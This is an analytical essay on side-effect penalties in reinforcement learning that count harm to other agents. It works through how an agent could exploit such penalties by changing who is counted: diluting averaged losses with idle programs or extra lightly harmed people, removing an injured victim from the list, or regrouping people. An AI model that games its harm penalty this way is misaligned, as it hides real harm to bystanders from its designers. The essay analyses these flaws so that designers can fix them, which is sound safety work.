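# How side-effect penalties can reward an AI agent for changing who is counted

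## Penalties that count other agents, and how the count can change

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score for effects its task did not call for. AI safety researchers proposed these penalties because designers leave things out of objectives. If a robot is scored only on carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase on the shortest path. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot should leave alone, so the designer adds a general penalty that grows with the disturbance the robot causes.

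Some of these penalties depend on harm to other agents, usually people. Such a penalty combines the outcomes for many agents into one number, so it requires a counted set, meaning the agents whose losses or wellbeing go into the calculation. An acting agent that can influence the counted set might improve its score without doing any less harm, because the penalty is then calculated over a different group.

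Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. The designer sets a task reward for doing the job and subtracts the side-effect penalty multiplied by a penalty weight. The agent ignores its side effects if the weight is zero, and may not do the job at all if the weight is very large. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, picked the highest weight at which their agent still completed its task.

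The value of an agent's situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards usually discounted. Designers use it as a stand-in for wellbeing, or for the ability to get things done. A value function, written $V$, gives the value of every possible state.

The other part of the penalty is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares the result of an action. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent even for changes the agent didn't cause. If a human is eating a meal, any later task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so an agent penalized for lost possibilities has a reason to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the result with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing.

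Even then, the designer must decide when the default policy starts running. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the comparison restarts at every step, then once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the comparison runs from the beginning of the episode, when the door was shut, the agent has a reason to close it. The baseline also determines who is present, since a visitor who was going to arrive anyway is in the do-nothing state but not in the starting state.

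### From the agent's own abilities to effects on others

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, like several earlier ones, measured what the acting agent could still do afterwards, such as which states it could reach or which later tasks it could complete. These penalties protected other people only to the extent that their options resembled the agent's.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of its own value and the value it estimates for another agent. It estimates the other agent's value by working out what reward it would get itself if the two swapped places. This works when the two have roughly similar goals.

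Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and two colleagues at the University of Toronto went further in *Be Considerate* (2021). They start from a remark in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They argue that an agent should avoid damaging the wellbeing and agency of others, so the formula should include those others' value functions, which reflect their own needs and abilities. In one of their kitchen scenarios, an agent that plans only for its own return leaves the salt on a high shelf, where the next cook, who is shorter, takes longer to get it. Their 2022 version, presented at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, keeps the title and the main formulas.

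In the basic set-up the acting agent works alone until it reaches a final state $s'$, and the others act only after that, following fixed policies. The effect on them therefore enters the score once, at the last step:

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the task reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the paper calls caring coefficients, serve as a penalty weight. $F$ is the part that concerns other agents, and the paper gives several versions of it.

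The first is a probability-weighted sum. The designer supplies a finite set of value functions that others might have, and a probability $P(V)$ for each:

$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

An agent with this term gains by helping others as well as by sparing them. To leave only the second motive, the next version caps each value at its level in the starting state $s_0$:

$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

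The acting agent's score falls if it pushes some $V$ below its starting level, but the agent gets nothing extra for pushing $V$ above that level. The 2021 paper acknowledges that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

Neither version commits the designer to a number of agents. Each $V$ may belong to a different agent, or all of them may be guesses about one agent, or a single $V$ may already combine several agents. To tell individuals apart, the paper adds an index $i$ running from 1 to $n$, with a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each agent and a probability $P(V_{ij})$ that the $j$-th candidate value function is the true one for agent $i$:

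$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

This takes the place of $\alpha_2 F(s')$. The acting agent itself holds place 1 on the list. The last version replaces the outer sum by a minimum, so that only the agent who comes out worst matters:

$$\min_i\ \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take this rule from the "maximin" idea in welfare economics, which judges a society by its worst-off member and is often linked to the philosopher John Rawls. The conference version describes the rule in words, without the formula.

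The coefficients can have an odd effect inside that minimum, which neither version of the paper mentions. When values are positive, a larger $\alpha_i$ raises agent $i$'s entry and makes it less likely to be the lowest, so "caring" more about an agent protects it less. If an agent's coefficient is zero, its entry is also zero, which is then the minimum whatever happens to anyone else. When values are negative, as in the paper's experiments, where agents lose a point per step, a larger coefficient gives an agent more protection, as one would expect.

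### Levels, losses, totals and averages

These formulas differ in two ways that are easy to run together.

One difference between rules is whether they score how well agents fare or only how much worse off they have become. A level-based rule, such as the plain weighted sum or the worst-off rule, scores the agents' values directly. A loss-based rule scores only losses, where an agent's loss is the amount by which its value falls below its baseline value, or zero if it does not fall.

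The capped formula looks like a level-based rule, but a line of algebra turns it into a loss-based one. The smaller of two numbers equals the second minus whatever shortfall the first has against it, so

$$\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big) = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s_0) \;-\; \sum_V P(V)\max\big(0,\;V(s_0)-V(s')\big)$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it, and an agent that maximises the left side also minimises the expected loss. Krakovna and colleagues use the same identity to connect their reward with an older penalty on lost reachability. But this equivalence depends on the list and the probabilities staying fixed. If an action can add or delete entries, it can also change the first sum, and a rule written with capped values can then favour different actions from a rule written with losses. Two designers could therefore start from formulas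 that are interchangeable in every published experiment and end up with agents that pursue different goals.

The other difference is whether a formula gives a total or an average (per-capita) value, which its name may not show. *Be Considerate* writes its first formula as a sum, but the weights are probabilities that add up to one. If each of several agents contributes one value function and all are equally likely, as in the paper's six-agent illustration, the result is an average. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) likewise defines "utilitarian social welfare" as a sum of expected utilities weighted by the probability of each type of person, so doubling the population without changing the mix of types leaves the number unchanged. The indexed formula gives a true total if every $\alpha_i$ is 1, and an average over the list if every $\alpha_i$ is $1/n$.

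Philosophers have long debated this choice in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) writes average utilitarianism as a sum over welfare levels, each weighted by the share of the population living at it. Economists have begun to apply the same options to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an advanced AI that maximises average utility and is indifferent to the number of people. It places this AI's objective within a family of objectives in which one parameter, between 0 and 1, sets how much population size matters.

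A small example, not taken from any of these papers, illustrates the differences. Four bystanders each have value 10 in the baseline. The acting agent can take an action that helps its task but lowers one bystander's value by 8, to 2, and leaves the others unaffected.

| Quantity, over the four bystanders | Baseline | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 40 | 32 |
| Average value | 10 | 8 |
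| Lowest value | 10 | 2 |
| Total loss | 0 | 8 |
| Average loss | 0 | 2 |

Comparing these numbers assumes that 10 means the same for every bystander. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this among their limitations, because different agents may gain reward on very different scales and it is hard to say which coefficients would correct for the difference.

Now suppose the action earns 5 units of extra task reward. With a penalty weight of 1, a rule based on total loss subtracts 8, so the agent does not act. A rule based on average loss subtracts 2, so the agent acts. The average rule permits the action only because both rules use the same weight. If the designer raises the weight on the average to 4, the two rules agree about every possible action, as long as there are four bystanders. With five bystanders, the matching weight would be 5. For a fixed group, then, the choice between total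 and average is only a choice of penalty weight, and once the weights match, tests on that group will never show a difference between the two rules.

Other recent measures of effects on people fit the same scheme. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the space. It measures the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's actions influence what happens later. The bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant is subtracted from its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A positive difference means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, which happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. This is a comparison with a baseline, but unlike a loss in the strict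 sense, it can be negative when the bystander gains empowerment. The assistant's training objective does not include the bystander.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go the other way and build a level-based objective for a whole population. Each human $h$ has a power $I_h$, measured in bits and based on how many different goals that person could attain. The aggregate is

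$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. One of their axioms deals directly with a change in the count: adding a human of unlimited power must leave $P$ unchanged. It follows from the formula that adding anyone with limited power, meaning any actual person, lowers $P$. Heitzig and Potham do not pursue this, but they do expect problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to come up when the objective covers very large settings.

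### How the count can change

The counted set can grow when a fifth bystander is born, a computer starts a new program that the penalty covers, or somebody walks into the building whose occupants the penalty protects. It can also shrink when an agent dies, someone deletes a program, or a person leaves.

An agent that is left out, unlike one that is removed, is still there and suffers just as much. It either has no entry on the list or has one with a weight of zero, which is $\alpha_i = 0$ in the indexed sum.

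Finally, one agent may appear as several entries, or several agents as one. A person might hold five accounts, or a program might run in five copies, and it isn't obvious that these two cases should be counted the same way. Agents are merged whenever a designer represents a household or a company by a single value function. *Be Considerate* explicitly allows this, and under the capped formula one member's gain can then offset another's loss.

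Adding or removing agents usually requires a change in the world, but leaving out, splitting or merging them can happen entirely in the model the acting agent uses to compute its penalty. In a related problem, the acting agent keeps the same list of people but changes their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses an earlier proposal for collective decisions over time, under which the best policy may begin with actions that everybody dislikes if those actions bring people's later preferences into agreement.

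Under the formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, taken literally, the acting agent cannot change who is counted. The designer fixes the list, numbered 1 to $n$, along with the coefficients and the probabilities, before the agent does anything. The agent can change only how well those on the list fare. For its actions to change the count, the list would have to depend on the state, say as $N(s')$, and neither version of the paper includes such a rule.

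Real systems would probably have to update whom they count while they operate, because a household robot or a scheduling assistant meets people its designer never heard of. The 2021 paper suggests that designers might get the distribution over value functions by observing the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing. If the observation continues while the agent works, the agent's actions affect whom the system sees, and so whom it counts.

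### An incentive is not yet an opportunity

A rule rewards adding agents if its formula gives higher scores to possible states with more agents. Whether a given AI agent will act on that reward depends partly on what it can do. A robot that sweeps floors cannot create a fifth bystander, though it might be able to hold a door open for one. A software agent with permission to launch other software agents can add one with a single command.

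Krakovna and colleagues test for an interference incentive by setting the task reward to zero, which leaves only the side-effect term, and comparing every policy the agent could follow with the default policy. If any policy scores higher than the default, there is an interference incentive, because the agent would have a reason to interfere even without a task. The available policies depend on the environment, so the same reward formula can create an interference incentive in one environment and not in another. They also prove that their own reward, which uses a do-nothing baseline, never creates an interference incentive in a deterministic environment. However, they take the set of future tasks as given, so the proof does not cover cases where the agent can add tasks to the set or remove them.

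The method in *Be Considerate* has a related, documented loophole. Since the term for other agents is added only in the final state, an agent that expects a low value there may do better by never finishing, which avoids the penalty but leaves the harm in place. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the loophole closes for their first formula if there is no discounting, the task reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish. Under those conditions, an agent that never finishes loses an unlimited amount of task reward, while any policy that finishes loses a limited amount. This removes the incentive to delay without changing the formula for the others' wellbeing. A designer worried about agents changing who is counted could look for similar penalties, such as a deduction from task reward for every new program the agent starts.

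## Averaging the harm over everyone counted

An averaging rule adds up the losses of everyone in the counted set and divides by their number. Machine learning researchers already work mostly with averages. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on judging systems such as search engines, notes that researchers in that field nearly always compare systems by mean performance. This amounts to average utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if its average wellbeing is higher. Averaging also fits how engineers train models, since the standard method minimises the average error over a set of examples. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), on training language models from the choices of users with different preferences, likewise takes the users' mean utility as the learning target.

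Averaging also saves the designer from resetting the side-effect penalty's weight for every new group. Suppose a delivery robot delays everyone it passes, a loss of 0.1 each, and gets a reward of 5 for a delivery. The total loss is 0.4 in a house with 4 people and 40 in a railway station with 400. If the weight on total loss is 1, the robot delivers in the house and refuses in the station. The average loss is 0.1 in both places, so with one weight on the average the robot behaves the same way in each. That isn't always what a designer wants, because 400 delayed people lose a hundred times as much as four. But designers tend to tune weights in small test environments, and a weight on the total that works there can stop the agent from doing anything in a crowd.

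An average is also easier to measure than a total. The designer can estimate the mean loss for the whole station by checking 30 people picked at random. Estimating the total also requires the number of people present, which may be unknown. Sampling works badly, though, when the harm falls on very few people. If one person in 400 is badly hurt, a random sample of 30 misses that person 92.5 per cent of the time.

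### Weights that add up to one

Because the weights in the first formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are probabilities, which add up to one, a new entry can only get its share if the existing entries give some up. Suppose the new entry has probability $q$ and loss $\ell$, and the old entries keep their proportions to one another. If the expected loss was $\bar L$ before, it is now

$$(1-q)\,\bar L + q\,\ell$$

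If the newcomer loses nothing, the expected loss falls by the fraction $q$, the probability the model assigns to the newcomer. With five equally likely entries instead of four, $q$ is 1/5, which has the same effect as dividing by five instead of four. But $q$ can be larger, and if it is one half, a single addition halves the penalty.

The coefficients in the same paper's indexed formula need not add up to 1, so a newcomer can enter with a coefficient of 1 without changing anyone else's.

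Papers that use averages often defend them with arguments for sums. *The Sign Estimator* cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that, under certain axioms about rational preference and equal treatment, the only acceptable measure of social welfare is the sum of individual utilities. The paper then takes the mean as its target, which is harmless when the population of users is fixed. *Pessimistic Evaluation* makes the step between sum and mean explicit, dropping the division by population size because both systems under comparison serve the same people. Neither argument gives a reason to prefer an average when the agent can change how many people there are.

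### Dilution

In the earlier example of the four bystanders, the total loss $L$ is 8, the number of agents $n$ is 4, and the average loss is 2. Now let the acting agent bring in $m$ more agents who lose nothing. None of the papers named so far works out what happens next, but it follows from the definition of an average:

$$\frac{L}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{L}{n+m}$$

This is dilution: the average falls although the original harm stays the same. With a penalty weight of 5, the figures are as follows.

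| Unaffected agents added | Average loss | Penalty | Saved by the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 5.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |

The injured bystander loses 8 in every row. An agent that is going to take the harmful action anyway would give up as much as 2 units of task reward to bring in a fifth bystander, but less for each one after that. If each addition reduces its task reward by 0.5, it adds five bystanders and stops. If the additions are programs, and launching each one reduces its task reward by 0.001, it launches 196, giving up about 0.2 units of reward to lower the penalty from 10 to 0.2.

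Making additions with only a small loss of reward can also change whether the agent does the harm. The action in the example earns 5 units of task reward, so a penalty of 10 deters it. If each added program reduces the reward by 0.5, the lowest combined total of the penalty and these deductions is 6.94, so the agent still leaves the bystander alone. If each reduces it by 0.001, the lowest total is about 0.4, so the agent launches the programs and takes the action.

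The newcomers don't even have to be unharmed. If each loses $\ell$, the new average is $(L+m\ell)/(n+m)$, which is lower than the old one whenever $\ell$ is below $L/n$. Suppose the agent brings in four people and each of them loses 1. The average loss falls from 2 to 1.5 while the total harm rises from 8 to 12. At a weight of 5 the agent saves 2.5 units by harming four more people. (An average can also fall because the worst-affected agent drops out of it, which depends on whether ceasing to exist counts as a loss.)

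A rule that averages values instead of losses rewards different additions. After the harmful action the average value is 8, so newcomers raise it only if their own value is above 8. The loss-based rule rewards adding anyone whose wellbeing hasn't dropped, however low it is. Adding four people whose value is 1 both before and after the action would cut the average loss from 2 to 1, even though it would lower the average value from 8 to 4.5. A program that the agent has just created has no earlier value to compare against, so simple code would probably record its loss as zero.

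Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference incentives would not detect dilution, because it leaves out the task reward. Under an averaged loss with a do-nothing baseline, an agent that does nothing causes no loss and so receives no penalty, and no policy can do better. Dilution helps the agent only once the task gives it a reason to do harm. To detect dilution, a designer would have to keep the task reward and compare a harmful policy with the same policy plus additions to those counted. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may gain from dilution even without a task, because the average also includes losses it did not cause.

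Under some rules for groups, adding people cannot dilute a harm. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* defines "uplift" as a result in which every type of person does better with the AI system than alone, so a new type that does well cannot make up for an existing type that does badly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a worst-case rule, which scores a final state by the lowest value that any value function with non-zero probability gives it. Adding more value functions can never raise that minimum. However, neither rule measures how many people are worse off.

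### Average utilitarianism and the Egyptians

Philosophers know the same difficulty from average utilitarianism, a view they often discuss but seldom accept. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, lists Harsanyi and the ecologist Garrett Hardin among the view's few defenders.

A well-known objection to averaging is that it makes a decision depend on people who have nothing to do with it. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good for a couple to have a child depends on whether the child's wellbeing will be above that average, and therefore on how well off people were in ancient Egypt. Jeff McMahan raised this problem in 1981, and it became known as the "Egyptology objection" after Derek Parfit used the Egyptians as an example in 1984. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces it to non-separability,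 which means that the better of two additions to a population can depend on facts about the people already in it. An averaged penalty is also non-separable, so whether the agent injures the bystander in the example can depend on how many strangers are on its list.

One fix is to average within smaller groups and add up the results. The philosopher Kalle Grill has proposed using generations as the groups, so that the ancient Egyptians no longer share an average with children born today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the same objection applies within each generation, because an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her own day, whom she could never reach or hear of.

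They also show that this sum of averages can rise even when every person becomes worse off, because moving someone from one group to another can raise both groups' averages. Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

A designer could run into the same paradox by averaging losses within each room and adding the averages to get the penalty. In an invented example, two people in the kitchen lose 1 and 5, and one person in the hall loses 9. The room averages are 3 and 9, so the penalty is 12. The agent then moves the person who lost 5 into the hall and causes each of the three people to lose 1 more. The averages are now 2 in the kitchen and 8 in the hall, so the penalty falls to 10 even though everyone has lost more.

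Averages of wellbeing can also favour adding someone whose life is bad. Tarsney and colleagues calculate that if ten people have welfare 10, adding one person with welfare −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people with welfare 1 gives 8.5. The average therefore favours adding the one life of suffering. If the existing people are all extremely unhappy, adding someone slightly less unhappy even raises the average, and so counts as an improvement.

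### Experiments on averages and totals

Most philosophers take that last result as a reason to reject averages, but other people seem less sure. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. Four of these, with American participants, compared averages with totals, usually by asking which of two imaginary civilisations would be better or which the participant would prefer to come into existence.

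In one experiment, 789 participants (after exclusions) compared two civilisations with the same average happiness, one ten times the size of the other. Someone who cared only about averages would have been indifferent between them. On the whole, participants preferred the larger civilisation when the people were happy and the smaller one when they were unhappy, and the second preference was stronger.

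Another experiment, with 825 participants, held the total constant and varied the average. For instance, it compared 4,000 people at +60, on a scale from −100 to +100, with 6,000 people at +40. Participants clearly preferred the higher average. Only 47 per cent recognised that the totals were equal, but those who did had the same preference.

Caviola and colleagues then made the two considerations conflict. They asked 461 participants to compare 1,000 people at +100 with much larger groups at lower levels. Participants favoured 100,000 people at +90 over the small group and were about evenly split when the 100,000 were at +70. They favoured the small group when the larger group was at +50, even if it had a billion people.

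The experiment closest to dilution had 482 participants. One civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100, which the researchers described to participants as extreme suffering and a life not worth living. The other had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more at −10, −50 or −90. Participants tended to judge the larger civilisation better in all three versions, even when the extra people were at −90. But when the researchers asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who were less unhappy than the average, participants tended to call it bad. In the groups who judged unhappy civilisations, 35 per cent of participants favoured the average in the concrete cases and the total when answering the abstract question.

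Caviola and colleagues also told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard. Those told to think hard gave more weight to totals overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for the unhappy civilisations alone.

These participants judged whole civilisations, and nobody in the scenarios added people to hide an injury. The results therefore don't measure what people would think of an AI agent that did. But the results do suggest that a designer who asks people whether an averaging rule's rankings look right may hear no objections, especially if those people answer quickly.

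### Fixing the denominator in advance

A designer can stop dilution by fixing the divisor, $n_0$, before the agent acts. The penalty is then based on $L/n_0$, however many people are added later. In the example, $n_0$ is 4, so adding four unaffected people leaves the result at 2, and adding four people who each lose 1 raises it to 3.

But dividing by a constant only rescales the total, so the rule is now a sum and has any problems that sums have. It also loses the practical advantages of an average. An $n_0$ of 4 that suited the house would again make the robot refuse to deliver in the station. A random sample still gives the mean loss of the people now present, but to convert that into $L/n_0$ the designer must multiply by the number present and divide by $n_0$, which requires the headcount that averaging had made unnecessary.

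A compromise is to count people again at the start of each job, so that $n_0$ is 4 in the house and 400 in the station. The same weight then works in both places, and adding people during a job no longer lowers the average harm for that job. It can still lower the average for the next one. If an agent's objective covers a whole week and people are counted every morning, programs it launches on Monday night lower the average harm on Tuesday. The designer could prevent this by dividing by the number of people who would have been present if the agent had done nothing since the start of the week. The average then depends on how well the system can predict what would have happened without its actions.

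### A large background population

Dilution might also matter less in practice if the counted set is already large. Suppose the list contains 996 more people whom the harmful action does not touch. The average loss is then 0.008, so a weight of 5 gives a penalty of only 0.04 before the agent adds anyone. To get the penalty back to 10, the designer must raise the weight to 1,250. The first unaffected newcomer then lowers the penalty by about 0.01 instead of 2, and halving the penalty takes 1,000 newcomers instead of four.

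Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result of this kind. Let $Z$ be a background population that exists whatever the agent chooses, with average welfare $c$, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the two groups it is choosing between. Write $|X|$ for the size of $X$, and $V_c(X)$ for the total welfare in $X$ minus $c$ for each member. A little algebra shows that the average welfare of $X$ and $Z$ together exceeds $c$ by

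$$\frac{V_c(X)}{|X|+|Z|}$$

As $Z$ grows, the denominators for $X$ and $Y$ become nearly equal, so the comparison comes to depend on $V_c(X)$ and $V_c(Y)$ alone. These are sums, with $c$ as the critical level, the value at which adding one more agent leaves the total score unchanged. If $V_c(X)$ is greater than $V_c(Y)$, the average also ranks $X$ above $Y$ as soon as

$$|Z| > \frac{|X|\,V_c(Y)-|Y|\,V_c(X)}{V_c(X)-V_c(Y)}$$

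Tarsney and Thomas wrote this for welfare, but it also applies to a loss-based penalty if each loss counts as negative welfare. An unaffected background population then has an average welfare of zero, so $V_c$ is minus the total loss.

If $X$ is the four bystanders, with a total loss of 8, and $Y$ is the same four plus four newcomers who lose 1 each, the threshold is 4 unaffected people in the background. With five, the average loss is about 0.89 without the newcomers and 0.92 with them, so the agent no longer benefits from harming extra people. The threshold rises as the harm to each newcomer shrinks, to 76 for a loss of 0.1 each and 796 for 0.01.

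The theorem applies only when the total losses differ. If the newcomers lose nothing, the total is 8 with or without them, so the theorem doesn't determine the ranking. Averaging still rewards adding them, since $8/(8+|Z|)$ is smaller than $8/(4+|Z|)$ however large $Z$ is. But as $Z$ grows, this incentive for pure dilution becomes negligible relative to the penalty for the harm itself, as Tarsney and Thomas's stronger, "cardinal" form of convergence implies.

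The background must also be larger when the choice could add more agents. Tarsney and Thomas consider how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population. They assume 10 billion people now and $10^{17}$ in the future, with the future people better off, and measure the catastrophe's importance by an exchange rate between present wellbeing and risk. Under average utilitarianism, the rate is about 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with a background of $10^{13}$, and about 20 million with $10^{20}$, which matches the sum. A background of $10^{13}$ is a thousand times the size of the present generation, but it leaves the average far from the sum because the future population is much larger. Similarly, a thousand bystanders are a large background if the agent can let in five visitors, but not if it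 can start a million programs.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is enormous. They estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than $10^{10}$ people alive today. A designer could in principle put all those mammals on the list, but the penalty weight would then have to grow in proportion, and the rule would effectively be a sum. The Egyptology objection would also apply literally, because the dead would be counted only to keep the average stable.

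Tarsney and Thomas argue that decision-makers at different times would work against each other if each left out the past and averaged only over those its choice could still affect, as a defender of averages might propose. In their example, an early decision-maker can create either a person with welfare 0, whose life will be over before the next decision, or a person with welfare −1, who will live after it. The later decision-maker can create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6, and averages only over the lives still to come. If the early decision-maker creates the person at 0, the later one will create the one person at 6, because the average is then 6 rather than 5. If the person at −1 is included, creating the three people gives the higher average, 3.5 rather than 2.5. The early decision-maker wants the three people, so it creates the person at −1, although the person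 at 0 followed by the three would have been better by both decision-makers' calculations. An AI agent that recalculated its average over whoever remained could have the same conflict with its own later decisions.

A 2022 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* comes closest to describing dilution as a strategy, though in its example an outsider does the adding. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with lives close to neutral and send proof of it. With a huge background population whose average welfare is near zero, the average utilitarians would start to act almost as if they were maximising the total. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that there are many real opportunities to do this, since the universe may already contain a background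 population too large for anyone to shift its average. The list in an AI agent's penalty would usually be much shorter. On a shared server, someone who wanted another company's agent to be less careful could start a few thousand idle programs that the agent's penalty counts.

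## Adding up the harm

If the penalty uses the total loss, the agent cannot dilute it by adding a thousand idle programs to the server. Injuring one of the four bystanders causes a total loss of 8, and each program adds a loss of zero, so the total is still 8.

Harming extra people, which could lower an averaged penalty, always raises a summed one.

A penalty on total harm counts each victim in full. A weight of 1.25 on the total matches a weight of 5 on the average over four people. With that weight on the total, injuring a second bystander just as badly as the first adds another 10 to the penalty, whether the building holds four people or four thousand. With a weight of 5 on the average over four thousand people, the second injury would add 0.01.

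### Why unaffected agents drop out

Sums behave this way because they are separable. In the definition given in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, a ranking of populations is separable if, for any populations $X$, $Y$ and $Z$,

$$X+Z \succeq Y+Z \iff X \succeq Y$$

Here $X+Z$ is the two populations combined, and $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". $Z$ is the group whose situation is the same whichever option the agent picks, and it cancels out of the comparison. An additive rule uses some function $f$ to turn each individual's welfare into a number, then adds up the results. Every additive rule is separable. In a loss-based penalty, each individual's number is minus their loss.

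This is convenient for a designer because the agent doesn't need to know how many people there are or anything about people it cannot affect. It can ignore the ancient Egyptians and the occupants of the building next door. Two robots in separate buildings can each compute a penalty for their own building, and the sum is the correct penalty for both. The total also doesn't depend on how people are grouped. In the earlier example of the kitchen and the hall, the sum of the room averages fell, but the total loss rises from 15 to 18.

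### Gains to others, and many small harms

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) arrives at a sum of losses from the study of what it means for an action to cause harm. The paper gives each person a default utility $d$, roughly what that person could reasonably expect. If an action causes an outcome with utility $u$ where an alternative would have led to $u'$, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,u')-u\big)$$

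and the largest such figure over all the alternatives is the harm the action does. Suppose a waiter can expect a 20-dollar tip and the diner has only 5 dollars. A tip of 5 dollars does no harm, and a tip of 1 dollar does 4 dollars' worth. The paper treats the sum of these harms over individuals as the most straightforward measure of "societal harm".

A sum of this kind does not count benefits. In one of the paper's examples, five hospital patients will die unless each receives a different organ, and a healthy passer-by called Billy could supply all five. Maximising total utility favours killing Billy. Minimising the sum of harms favours leaving him alone if the default is that everyone's health takes its present course, because taking his organs would then harm him and leaving him alone would harm nobody.

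That result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Billy's life has value 10, each patient's life has value 3 today, and death counts as 0 (these numbers are not the paper's). If the baseline is the starting state, letting the five patients die causes a total loss of 15, while killing Billy causes a loss of 10, so the sum favours taking his organs. If the baseline is what happens when the hospital does nothing, the patients die in the baseline too, so their deaths don't count as losses. Summing losses therefore never favours harming one person to give others gains above the baseline, but it can favour doing so to prevent larger total losses to others.

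An agent with a summed penalty will also cause one grave harm to avoid enough slight ones. *Quantifying Harm* discusses an observation by the philosopher Alastair Norcross that most people think one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them. But if harms are summed and a headache counts for anything, some number of headaches must outweigh the death. Similarly, the delivery robot from the previous section would injure one bystander, a loss of 8, rather than delay 81 people at a loss of 0.1 each, a total of 8.1.

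Someone who defends adding up harms can answer with another of Norcross's cases. People with headaches drive out to buy medicine. If five million of them do so, each at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, about five will die, yet the trips seem worth making. *Quantifying Harm* explains the conflict by saying that people treat a small familiar risk, like driving, as zero and exaggerate a small unfamiliar one, like a leak of poisonous gas.

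The paper also suggests a fix for harm that falls too heavily on a few people. The designer lists certain groups in advance, perhaps every group of up to five people, and adds a fixed extra penalty whenever a group's average harm exceeds the average over everyone by more than some margin. The paper assumes a fixed set of people, but if the set can change, the average over everyone can change too, and with it whether the extra penalty applies. The injured bystander loses 8 and the average over all four is 2, a gap of 6, so a margin of 5 triggers the extra penalty. Suppose the agent then sends two of the unaffected bystanders out of the building, and the rule counts only the people still inside. The average rises to 4 and the gap falls to 4, so the agent avoids the extra penalty by removing people it never harmed.

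### When the victim drops off the list

Even without a surcharge, a sum of losses rewards the agent for removing the injured bystander from the counted set before the software computes the penalty, because the total loss then falls from 8 to 0.

With a weight of 1, the penalty of 8 was enough to deter the injury. But if the agent can injure the bystander and then get them off the list, it receives no penalty and keeps the 5 units of task reward. It would use any method of removal that reduces its reward by less than 5. If that method is killing the bystander, the rule permits the killing even though it deters the injury.

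A programmer could make this mistake unintentionally by writing code that loops over only the people who are present. Suppose a robot knocks someone down in a railway station, and an ambulance takes them away before the software computes the penalty, which would then leave out their loss. An average has the same flaw, since the average loss in the example falls from 2 to 0.

A designer can fix this by keeping the victim's entry. If the recorded loss stays at 8, the agent gains nothing by removing the victim. If a dead bystander gets a value of 0, the loss becomes 10 and the penalty for killing is larger than for injuring, though the right value for a dead bystander is disputed.

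### Adding up values instead of losses

A level-based sum responds differently from a sum of losses when an agent is added or removed. In the table, the newcomer has value 10 and no loss, and an agent dropped from the list contributes nothing to either total.

| Outcome | Total loss | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 40 |
| One bystander injured | 8 | 32 |
| Bystander injured, newcomer added | 8 | 42 |
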